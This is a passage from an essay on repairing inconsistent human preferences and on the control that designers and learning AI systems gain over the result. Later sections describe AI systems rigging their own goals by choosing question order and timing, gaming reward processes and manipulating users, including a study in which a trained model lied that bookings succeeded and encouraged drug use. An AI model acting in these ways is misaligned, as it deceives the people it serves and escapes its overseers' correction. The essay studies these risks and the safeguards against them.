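- In tremble models, she misses the best option with a probability below one half. She then picks at random from the rest, or tries for the second best and may miss that too.
- In models of costly control, she could choose accurately, but accuracy takes effort, so she accepts some risk of error.

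This result favours the swaps index over the Houtman–Maks rule less than it seems to. In all three families, the person's favourite on each menu is her most frequent choice from it, so her true ranking also contradicts the fewest choices. The two rules can pick different rankings only when the condition holds over all the menus together but fails on one of them. Suppose a man's true ranking is walk, book, film. Offered only the book and the film, he takes the film six times and the book four times. Offered all three, he takes the walk 20 times, the book eight times and the film twice. Overall he takes the book 12 times and the film eight, which meets the condition. The true ranking contradicts 16 of his choices and walk, film, book contradicts 14, so the Houtman–Maks rule picks the wrong ranking. The true ranking needs 18 swaps and the other 22, so the swaps index picks the true one. Nobody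 has shown that people often err in this way.

Ana's pooled counts don't meet the condition for any ranking. When choices are only between pairs, a ranking meets it by following every majority, and no ranking can follow all three majorities in a cycle. If she errs equally often on every pair or fits the Bradley–Terry model, her cycle must be an accident of small numbers. It should then disappear if an observer asked her about each pair 2,000 times, and Kemeny, least squares and the Bradley–Terry scores would all give the same ranking. If the cycle remained, both error models would be wrong about her and neither could justify a repair.

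An observer who recorded whether Ana was rested or tired has better evidence. Suppose she follows one ranking when rested and another when tired, with the same chance of a slip in both states. Her choices are nearly 150 times as probable under this model as under a single ranking with a constant chance of a slip. A model with two rankings can fit more patterns of choice, but dividing by six to allow for the extra ranking still leaves a factor of about 25.

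But that model fits two opposite readings. Either Ana's true ranking is walk, book, film and tiredness distorts it, or her true ranking is film, walk, book and being rested distorts it, perhaps because she then feels she ought to read. Each of her choices has the same probability under both readings, so further questions about the three activities would not show which is right. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has shown that a single underlying ranking exists, and this is hard to answer here from choices alone. A defender of true preferences can reply that choices are not the only evidence. If Ana turned out to enjoy her tired walks more than she had expected, that would be a reason to discount her tired choices against walking. But it would support only that correction for Ana, not a general rule for repairing everyone's preferences.

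### Axioms

A repair can also earn its place if it alone has a set of properties that seem reasonable in themselves. Apesteguia and Ballester prove this of the swaps index, up to a change of scale, with seven properties:

- Continuity: a small change in the data changes the index only slightly.
- Rationality: the index is zero exactly when one ranking fits every choice.
- Concavity: mixing two data sets gives at least as much inconsistency as the average of the two.
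- Piecewise linearity: the possible data sets divide into as many regions as there are rankings, and within a region the index of a mixture is the average of the parts.
- Ordinal consistency: what a small lapse adds depends only on how the person ranks the options on that menu.
- Disjoint composition: a small lapse on a long menu adds as much as the same lapse on two shorter menus that make up the long one.
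- Neutrality: renaming the options changes nothing.

The first four properties lead only to the general class of indices described earlier, in which the analyst sets the penalties. The last three fix the penalties. Ordinal consistency makes the penalty depend only on the ranking of the options on the menu. Disjoint composition makes it a sum over the better options that the person passed over, and neutrality makes each of those options add the same amount. Changing the list of properties produces a different index.

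| Properties | Resulting index |
|---|---|
| All seven | Swaps index |
| All but neutrality | Swaps index with a separate weight for each pair of options |
| All but ordinal consistency | Swaps index with weights that depend on positions in the ranking |
| The first four only | Any set of penalties the analyst likes |
| The first four and a rule that only the costliest option passed over counts | Varian's index |
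| The same, with neutrality and a further rule for long menus | Houtman–Maks rule |

Of the seven properties, the Houtman–Maks rule lacks only disjoint composition, but whether we require that property can affect which activity comes first for Ana's hour. With her ten extra choices from all three activities, the Houtman–Maks rule put the film first and the swaps index put the walk first. We can define a range of rules between them by adding, in each choice, a penalty of 1 for the first better option she passed over and an extra λ for the second. Setting λ to 0 gives the Houtman–Maks rule, and setting it to 1 gives the swaps index. The total penalty is 33 + 5λ for the ranking film, walk, book and 34 + 2λ for walk, book, film, so the film comes first if λ is below one third and the walk comes first if it is above. All these rules have the other six properties.

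Apesteguia and Ballester give two reasons for disjoint composition. The first is that economists build their accounts of welfare from comparisons between pairs, so a measure of lost welfare should do the same. The second is that disjoint composition lets the analyst compress all the data into one table of pairwise counts. That is convenient, but convenience is a weak reason to recommend that Ana go for a walk. The first reason doesn't show that passing over two better options is exactly twice as bad as passing over one. Someone who presses the wrong button on a lift, for example, has made one mistake, however many other buttons would have served her better.

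Dropping neutrality gives the analyst even more freedom. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest doing so when she knows something about the options, such as their prices, and wants to treat some pairs differently. But the analyst can then make any of Ana's six rankings win by giving tiny weights to the choices that contradict it and large weights to all the others.

The axioms are also most persuasive for people who are nearly consistent. Ordinal consistency and disjoint composition concern only small departures from choices that fit a ranking perfectly. Piecewise linearity and concavity extend the penalties for those small departures to everyone else, including someone like Ana, whose best ranking contradicts 25 of her 60 choices. A reader might accept the penalties for occasional lapses and still doubt that they apply to someone as inconsistent as Ana.

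Axioms turn a vague choice between two formulas into a clear question, such as whether a lapse on a long menu is one mistake or several. The observer's answer determines which rule to use, but it depends on her own view of what a mistake is, and other axioms would lead her to other repairs. The geometric mean, for example, has its own axiomatic characterisation, and it ranks Ana's options in the order walk, film, book.

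### Simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot find out what someone wants by Occam's razor alone, the common scientific practice of choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function, which gives what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, but they assume he knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits her behaviour, because he can pair it with a planner that produces what she actually does whatever the reward function is.

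This matters because a machine might act on the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function consistent with everything it has seen under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Results like this usually disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations of Ana then come out among the simplest:

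- She wants nothing, and behaves as she does for no reason.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
- At each moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

The simplest explanation that fits her, whatever it is, produces her behaviour when its planner is run on its reward function. A few more lines of code turn that description of her behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest. The program for an absurd explanation might even use an accurate account of her tastes to predict what she does, and still assign her a different reward function.

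An observer can similarly reverse any sensible explanation by negating the reward function and having the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest. The two changes cancel, so Ana's predicted behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is hardly longer than the original, so the observer can't use simplicity to tell whether Ana likes walks and pursues them competently or hates them and pursues them by mistake.

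Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It must include the strength of each of her biases, such as exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for wine. It must also specify what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. One study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They argue that the sensible explanation is more complex but don't prove it. If they are wrong, it would still be only as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity would not favour it.

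The results also depend on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the sensible explanation as a single digit and make every other explanation enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding the largest number in a list. Most languages can, so the assumption is a weak point only in principle.

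Armstrong and Mindermann offer an encouraging reply to their own result. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. So people must share assumptions that they didn't learn by observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones, together with enough data, will let us infer the rest. The assumptions they have in mind are stronger than simplicity alone, which is too weak, but weaker than the assumption that people maximise their reward with random noise, which is too strong because it leaves no room for systematic bias.

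We can rule out the absurd explanations of Ana's choices with the modest assumption that, within a given state, she chooses an activity more often the more she wants it. Every repair in the earlier sections assumed something of this kind. But this doesn't settle whether her rested ranking or her tired one shows what she wants. An observer who says that tiredness impairs her judgement is adding another, more contested normative assumption. Most people would accept it about signing a contract at midnight, but fewer would accept it about wanting to watch a film after work.

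### What she wants her preferences to be

Perhaps Ana should supply the missing assumption herself. People have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call higher-order preferences. For example, Ana might wish she cared less for films.

Armstrong has looked for ways to combine a person's everyday values and higher-order preferences into one utility function. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he describes two approaches. One is to extend the everyday values first and then fit them to the higher-order preferences. The other is to settle the higher-order preferences first and then bring the everyday values into line with them. He says that nobody yet knows which works better.

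A procedure that starts from everyday preferences could run as follows:

1. List her preferences and give each a weight for how strongly she holds it.
2. List her preferences about those preferences, also with weights.
3. Combine the higher-order preferences into a single verdict on each everyday preference, and raise or lower its weight accordingly.
4. Combine the reweighted preferences into one ranking.

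Suppose Ana's 60 choices are her everyday preferences, the Kemeny method combines them, and her wish to care less for films reduces the weight of every choice of a film. If the reduction is 5 per cent, the film still comes first. If it is 10 per cent, the film's lead over the walk falls from 4 to 2.8 and the book's lead over the film rises from 2 to 2.9, so the Kemeny method now overrules the film's lead and the walk comes first. The result depends on the percentage assigned to her wish, and Ana has probably never thought of it as a number.

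Applying the wish first makes it count for much more. If the observer rules out every ranking that puts the film first, and then picks the remaining ranking that contradicts the fewest of Ana's choices, he gets walk, book, film, however faint the wish was. So the order of these two steps, which is part of the observer's method, can decide what Ana does with her hour.

Higher-order preferences also conflict. Ana might wish she cared less for films and also wish she could enjoy them without feeling guilty. To decide between these wishes, she needs a preference of a still higher order, such as wanting to be easier on herself, and that may conflict with another preference of the same order. These conflicts need not end at some level, and most people have no settled views beyond the second order.

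Stopping at the second level and letting it overrule the first needs its own defence, because a second-order preference is still only something a person wants. A vague desire to be more reasonable should probably not cancel a deep love for a particular person, even though the desire is one level higher. Adding up the weights at all levels avoids this problem, but it gives higher-order preferences no special authority, and the observer must again choose the weights.

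Some higher-order preferences refer to themselves. If Ana wants simple principles to count for more, her wish is itself a simple principle, so it would raise its own weight, and a wish for them to count for less would lower it. A procedure can block these loops by letting each preference affect only those below it. But it then cannot take into account a wish that applies to the whole procedure, such as "I reject any ranking of my preferences that someone else worked out for me", which many people would share.

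These preferences are no steadier than the ones they are meant to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. They conclude that an observer can't simply adopt a person's view of her own rationality, because that view could have been different.

It is still her view, though, so it has a claim that λ and the observer's other choices lack. When several repairs fit Ana's choices about equally well, a wish she holds steadily is a good reason to pick one of them. That reason is weaker when the wish is faint or comes from a single conversation.

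### What she would want after ideal reflection

Many philosophers have argued that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she had full information and reasoned well. This explains how she can be wrong about what she wants. Suppose Ana avoids walks because she falsely believes the park is closed. With full information she would drop that belief, and her choices would reflect her real preference.

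Ana knows what walks, books and films are like, so correcting false beliefs is not enough to repair her preferences. Idealisation also has to settle conflicts between things she wants for their own sake. If she can't decide from what she knows now whether to follow her rested or her tired self, it is hard to see which additional fact would let her decide.

Full information may also be impossible for one person to have. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could grasp what it is like to live every life open to her and compare those lives fairly. Some lives feel the way they do only to people who have not lived the others. Someone able to appreciate them all might have changed so much that her judgment would no longer represent the person she was before. The order in which she learned about the lives could also affect her judgment, just as the order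 of questions did.

Suppose we specify the process of reflection in more detail. We then have to say how much weight she should give to simplicity, whether she should decide in a calm mood or an excited one, and which experiences she should have. There are three places to look for the answers, and each has a problem:

- We could look for a procedure that is best for everybody, whatever they care about. But judging one procedure better than another seems to require values, which the procedure was supposed to supply.
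- We could use the procedure that Ana favours now. She may be undecided about it, and if she isn't, she might still be wrong about it in the way that she can be wrong about anything else.
- We could use the procedure that she would favour after ideal reflection. This is circular, and too many procedures pass the test. Brainwashing would pass if it left its victim grateful for the treatment.

Defenders of ideal reflection can answer that all this matters only if different procedures lead to different results, and perhaps they converge. People are similar to one another, and one person at different times is more similar still, so the effects of mood, reading order and meals may disappear over a long enough period. Freivogel's simulations give this hope a little indirect support, but nobody can test it directly.

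A more modest defence accepts that reflection could have several end points and relies on what they have in common. Ordinary concepts are useful despite their vague edges, and Ana might likewise end up preferring the walk to the book on most of the paths her reflection could plausibly take. That would be enough to rule out the book, as the four analyses in her multiverse did. But it would not settle the choice between the walk and the film, which is where the repairs differ.

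Others recommend acting as though reflection converges. If it does, someone who defers to it gains, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other, so she loses nothing. The argument works for a person who is unsure what she values but fails for someone with firm convictions, who could lose something she cares about now by deferring to an arbitrary procedure.

### Making a preference instead of finding one

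All five grounds run into trouble where Ana's choices and the facts about her activities no longer favor one repair over another. One explanation is that there is nothing further to find, and a repair makes a preference out of her choices. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong denies that there is a "true essence of human value" for a method to reach. He thinks people have pieces of values, each defined in situations they have met or imagined, which contradict one another when someone tries to combine them. If there were a true essence, some method would have to succeed in theory. Without one, he says, theory guarantees neither success nor failure.

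Armstrong compares this to stretching an old concept over new facts. Sometimes only one extension makes sense. Energy meant something slightly different after Einstein, but physicists had a clear successor to the old concept. Temperature has two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. He also mentions the American claim that all men are created equal, which people later extended to votes for women. The men who wrote it did not intend that, but he thinks the original claim leads fairly directly to the extension. Ana's preference for an hour in an unknown state looks more like the temperature case, because her rested ranking and her tired ranking could each reasonably count as its successor.

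Even if a repair creates Ana's preference instead of uncovering it, the repair can still be faulty. The new ranking can rest on a false belief about the park or ignore a wish that she has held for years. It can also contradict more of her choices than its reverse does, as the ranking book, film, walk does. Each of these is a fault by standards Ana already has, so an observer can identify it without assuming that a hidden ranking exists.

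Several rankings pass those checks, and the constructive view changes what the observer should do about them. If Ana had a hidden ranking, he could reasonably keep collecting evidence until he was confident enough to act for her. If she has none, more evidence about her past choices won't help him decide between the walk and the film. He can tell her that both fit what she has done, explain what each would overrule, and ask her to decide. Her answer may depend on whether she is rested or tired that day, but she would be deciding with the alternatives in front of her, which she wasn't in any of her 60 choices.

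## How much control this gives the designer and the AI

An observer who hands the decision back to Ana still chooses when to ask her and which activities to mention first. Her 60 choices leave the timing and order open, and either can determine how she spends her hour. Latitude is the range of final utilities that someone can produce through choices the data leave open. Designers have latitude before learning starts, when they decide how a system will collect and repair people's choices. An AI system that learns about people while acting for them also has it, because it can choose its own questions and adjust them to each answer.

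### What the designer decides in advance

A designer can change Ana's hour in at least four ways without altering how she answers any question.

| Designer's decision | What can come first for Ana |
|---|---|
| How often to ask about each pair | Any of the three activities, under least squares |
| Which rule to use | The film under Kemeny, the walk under least squares |
| Which contexts count | The walk if only rested choices count, the film if only tired ones do |
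| Where reflection starts and stops | Any of the three, if she compares only neighbours in her ranking |

Designers can also change the answers people give. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies how people compare short sequences of actions. In its example game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Someone could prefer the sequence that earns more points or the one with fewer bad moves, and a detour for a coin can be better by one standard and worse by the other.

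Most learning systems assume that people go by total points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues picked a standard and tried to get people to follow it, instead of finding out which one they already used. Showing people the relevant calculation or training them brought their answers close to the chosen standard. Rewording the question had a clear effect only in some cases. When people trained on one task moved to another, their answers no longer fitted one of the standards at all, perhaps because they were tired.

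Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these methods leave a person's underlying reward function alone and change only how she expresses it. That is plausible in a game whose scoring the researchers already know, but Ana may have no settled ranking of the walk and the film. Teaching her a standard for comparing them could create the preference that the system then records.

The designer probably has the most latitude on questions where people lack stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another, but that many questions about values are open-ended or ambiguous. On those questions, a system may learn a random answer or the effect of the question's wording. The paper cites research in which people answered the same question months apart and gave almost unrelated answers.

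### What an AI can do while it learns

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways a capable AI could influence the answers that determine its goals. It could choose whom to ask each question, or wait to ask until people were tired. It could use leading questions or ambiguous words. If it had to generalise from a few examples, it could choose trolley problems that would produce the principle it favoured. At the extreme, it could threaten people or take over the channel that carries their answers.

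Much milder methods are enough with Ana. Suppose a machine questions her by the adviser's rule, under which her pooled majorities can put any of the three activities first. To favour one activity, the machine asks her to choose between the other two, then between the one she picked and the one it is favouring. It never says anything false, and it records every answer correctly.

Ana's answers vary, so the machine can't be certain of success. The table shows the chance that each activity comes first if she keeps choosing in the same proportions as in her record. In the last column, the machine also waits until she is rested or tired, whichever suits its purpose.

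| Activity the machine favours | Order and timing random | Machine picks order | Machine picks order and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 37.5% | 56.5% | 76% |
| Book | 26% | 45% | 72% |
| Film | 36.5% | 55.5% | 78% |

A machine has a reason to do this only if some answers make its own task easier. Armstrong calls the resulting behaviour motivated value selection. In his example, an agent is evenly split over whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point if that is the right aim. The agent can ask its programmers which aim is right, and it already expects them to say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. It doesn't ask, because it would then stay evenly split, cause three deaths and expect to score half of 3, or 1.5.

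Armstrong's first remedy is to require that no action change the probability the agent expects to give each aim later. An agent that expects to hear "cake" would then already have to believe that cake is the right aim. But the agent could still have a reason to avoid information. Suppose it can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which it can make three of. If a reliable source is about to say "the right aim is the harder one to make", hearing it leaves cake and death equally likely but lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would avoid the source. The requirement must therefore hold given any fact the agent might learn. Armstrong isn't sure how to build an agent that meets this stricter requirement, or whether it is too strict to be useful.

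### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem formally. In its example, a child can ask either parent what career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 if banking is the goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is the goal, so banking is the easier goal to score well on.

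A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R for each history h, the record of everything the agent did and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule linking reward functions to the facts of the world such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ, which here are the possible combinations of what the parents would say. The agent's actions can provide evidence about which environment it is in, but the correct reward function depends only on the environment.

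A process is unriggable if, after any history, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does next. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can be influenceable. The child's process can be any of these types, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
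|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | None on average, but it decides the career if they disagree |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | It decides the career |

The middle case can't be uninfluenceable. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, and a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. Both goals would therefore have to be right in that world.

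An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two sides, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Whether or not it swaps them, it has a 50 per cent chance of being rewarded for white winning, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent will swap them, and the programmers will get an agent that tries to lose.

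Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process gives the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the uninfluenceable process can require odd goals. In the middle case of the table, for example, if both parents would say "banker", the child's correct goal becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

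Riggable processes can do worse, because they can lead the child to accept a certain loss in order to end up with an easier reward function. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway and scores 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, instead of 1 as a doctor. But asking the father would have given 1 point more under either reward function.

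Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to this loss. Not every riggable process leads to it, but each one would under some relabelling of the candidate reward functions.

### The counterfactual remedy and its price

To remedy this, Armstrong and colleagues propose making the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. The agent can't influence a function that somebody wrote an hour ago, but if somebody will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own. If we instead tell it to maximise the function somebody would have written in an hour had we never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

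The designer picks a default policy. In each possible environment, that policy would lead to certain histories, and the original learning process assigns a reward function to each. The average of these reward functions becomes the reward function for that environment, whatever the agent actually does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions by trial and error. Their agent moved around a grid of 12 squares, with money one step above its starting point and a stethoscope one step below. The father stood one step away and the mother two steps away in the other direction. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct in the table's scores for both agents.

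| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

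In the second row, the ordinary agent already had enough information to predict the answer "doctor". It calculated a high expected reward of 4.9 because, as long as it hadn't asked, it kept half its weight on the banker's reward.

These results show that the remedy works as designed in a small world where the agent knows the probabilities. They don't show that the mother's answer is the right one, because that answer depends on a default the designers chose. The remedy stops the machine from choosing among the possible rankings, but the designers can still do so by setting the default. Suppose Ana's machine must act on the ranking she would have given if it had asked her to compare the walk with the book, and then the book with the film. Her majority answers then put the walk first. Other defaults put the film or the book first.

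This approach also demands a lot of the designer. The machine has to estimate answers to questions nobody asked. The designer has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in a way the machine can apply to the real world, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave open. The designer also has to get the rules right from the start, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to correct.

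An earlier proposal by Armstrong makes corrections easier. Suppose an agent currently maximises u and a signal tells it to maximise v instead. The designer pays it a fixed compensation at the change, so that its score becomes

v − (expected v if the change happens) + (expected u if the change is blocked)

If the agent expects to score 3 with its present utility function and 10 with the new one, the change is worth 10 − 10 + 3 = 3, so the agent has no reason to encourage or prevent it. But the agent pursues its present goal as though that goal would never change. It will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and might build other agents without one.

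### When the AI can change what people want

The child's parents have fixed opinions, but an AI may also change the opinions it is learning from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person between these states.

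In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his ordinary state, seeing them is worth −100 to him. Afterwards he believes them, and seeing more is worth 100 each time. If the AI maximises the total of Bob's evaluations over three steps, using his preferences at each step, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses 100 and then gains 200. Bob never wants this in his ordinary state but always wants it once converted. Carroll and colleagues point out that with a different story the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable, so the designer can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob to listen to.

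They compare eight possible goals for the AI, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the AI's influence |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, or push someone into a life he comes to hate |
| The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping the person to improve on that course |
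| The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter the natural course | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
| The person's at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still rewards clickbait |
| One state of mind that the designer judges to be correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still push the person away from that state |
| Every possible state of mind, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

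Several of these depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in total and at each step. Someone must still choose the baseline and the measure of distance, and Ana's data showed that different measures can favour different activities. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population whose norms change.

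Training can produce the behaviour that these models predict. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who rated this highly. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, it learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with almost everyone else.

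Williams and colleagues used other language models to play the users. They don't claim that most real people would respond like this, but argue that a small minority is enough. They also tried two safeguards. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's results on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using a language model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

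The evidence from real people is about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the experts chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

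Changing someone's view on an issue differs from changing what she wants, and giving people information is often a legitimate way to influence them. But the systems in these experiments were trying to persuade. An AI that elicits preferences can have the same skills, and the person talking to it may think it is only asking questions.

### Is the latitude harmless?

This control would matter little if every reasonable repair were good enough. Armstrong has proposed a way to build a utility function from a person's preferences that leaves many steps open. He hopes that every version avoids disaster, so that the choices at those steps are unimportant. Part of his reason is that people have strong, general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, and a procedure that includes these preferences should avoid outcomes that violate them.

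Armstrong also argues that a very capable AI should recognise any failure that we would recognise. If it considered ending all close human relationships because they are sometimes painful, it would see that most people would hate the result. He warns that arguments of this type need care. A reader pointed out that this one works only if the AI takes part in the repair, since its intelligence can't improve a utility function that engineers compute separately and give it. Armstrong's idea is that the AI would approximate an ideal procedure, so the argument depends on that procedure being right.

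For Ana alone, the hope seems justified, since a walk and a film are both pleasant and even with the book she loses only an hour. But "avoids disaster" is a low standard, and a small bias repeated across many people adds up. If a company that sells films let its system choose the order and timing of its questions, the chance that the film came first would rise from 36.5 to 78 per cent for each customer like Ana. Customers would have no obvious complaint, because the system would have asked fair questions and recorded their answers accurately.

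Armstrong describes a case that makes the hope harder to rely on. If an AI tells someone "this is what you really prefer", she will almost inevitably say no, perhaps because she dislikes having the answer imposed on her. He suggests involving her in building the utility function. He adds that, if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it, to counteract her impulse to rebel. One reader preferred to let people change the result and learn from experience, and thought they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation.

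The reader's argument is stronger. One of the main ways to find out whether a utility function is safe is to see whether the person objects to it. If the AI nudges her until she accepts it, her acceptance doesn't show that the function is safe, because the same nudging could make her accept a bad one. Armstrong's hope also concerned the range of reasonable repairs to preferences she already has, and an AI that changes her preferences is no longer limited to that range.

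### What safeguards can do

A designer who commits to a rule before seeing the data can't try several and report the one whose result she likes. If she publishes the rule, other people can check that she kept to it. But if she can guess how people will answer, she can still choose a rule that suits her. Committing early also preserves any mistakes in the rule, and if it fixes the person's early preferences too, Carroll and colleagues' lock-in problem applies.

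Asking the questions in random order stops the machine from choosing the order that suits it. If it still controls the timing, though, it can give the walk a 58 per cent chance of coming first, the book 46 per cent or the film 64 per cent, depending on which it favours. The designer therefore has to randomise the timing too. Even then, Ana's three answers would form a cycle 28.5 per cent of the time, and in those cases the random order would decide which activity won. It is better to ask every question at random times and keep all the answers, so that no early answer can prevent a later one from being collected. The designer must still choose how to repair the full record.

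An outside reviewer can run a multiverse analysis that varies the question order as well as the rule. She needs the final utility function and a record of what the system asked, whom it asked and when. A reader of *Values determined by “stopping” properties* suggested looking for what stays the same across all the ways an AI could put its questions. Armstrong replied that people's values are contradictory, and their values about their values especially so. Ana's case supports him, because no pair of options comes out in the same order in all three rankings that the adviser's rule can produce. A review of her case would at least show that the question order decided the result. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also look separately at the people most open to influence, since an average over all users can hide what happens to 2 per cent of them.

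If Ana can reopen the result, she can correct mistakes that nobody foresaw, but this conflicts with the advice to settle everything in advance. If the machine benefits more from some corrections than others, it has an incentive to influence when she asks for one. It is also unclear which self has authority when a person changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. Users also have to do the work of correcting. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose impulsive behaviour misrepresents her interests. She can teach an engagement-driven algorithm what she really wants only if she plans far enough ahead.

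Armstrong's compensation scheme could reduce the conflict. If the machine's expected score were the same whether or not Ana reopened the result, it would have no reason to discourage her or to choose a moment when she was tired. But it would also have no reason to keep the option working, so someone other than the machine would have to check that Ana could still use it.
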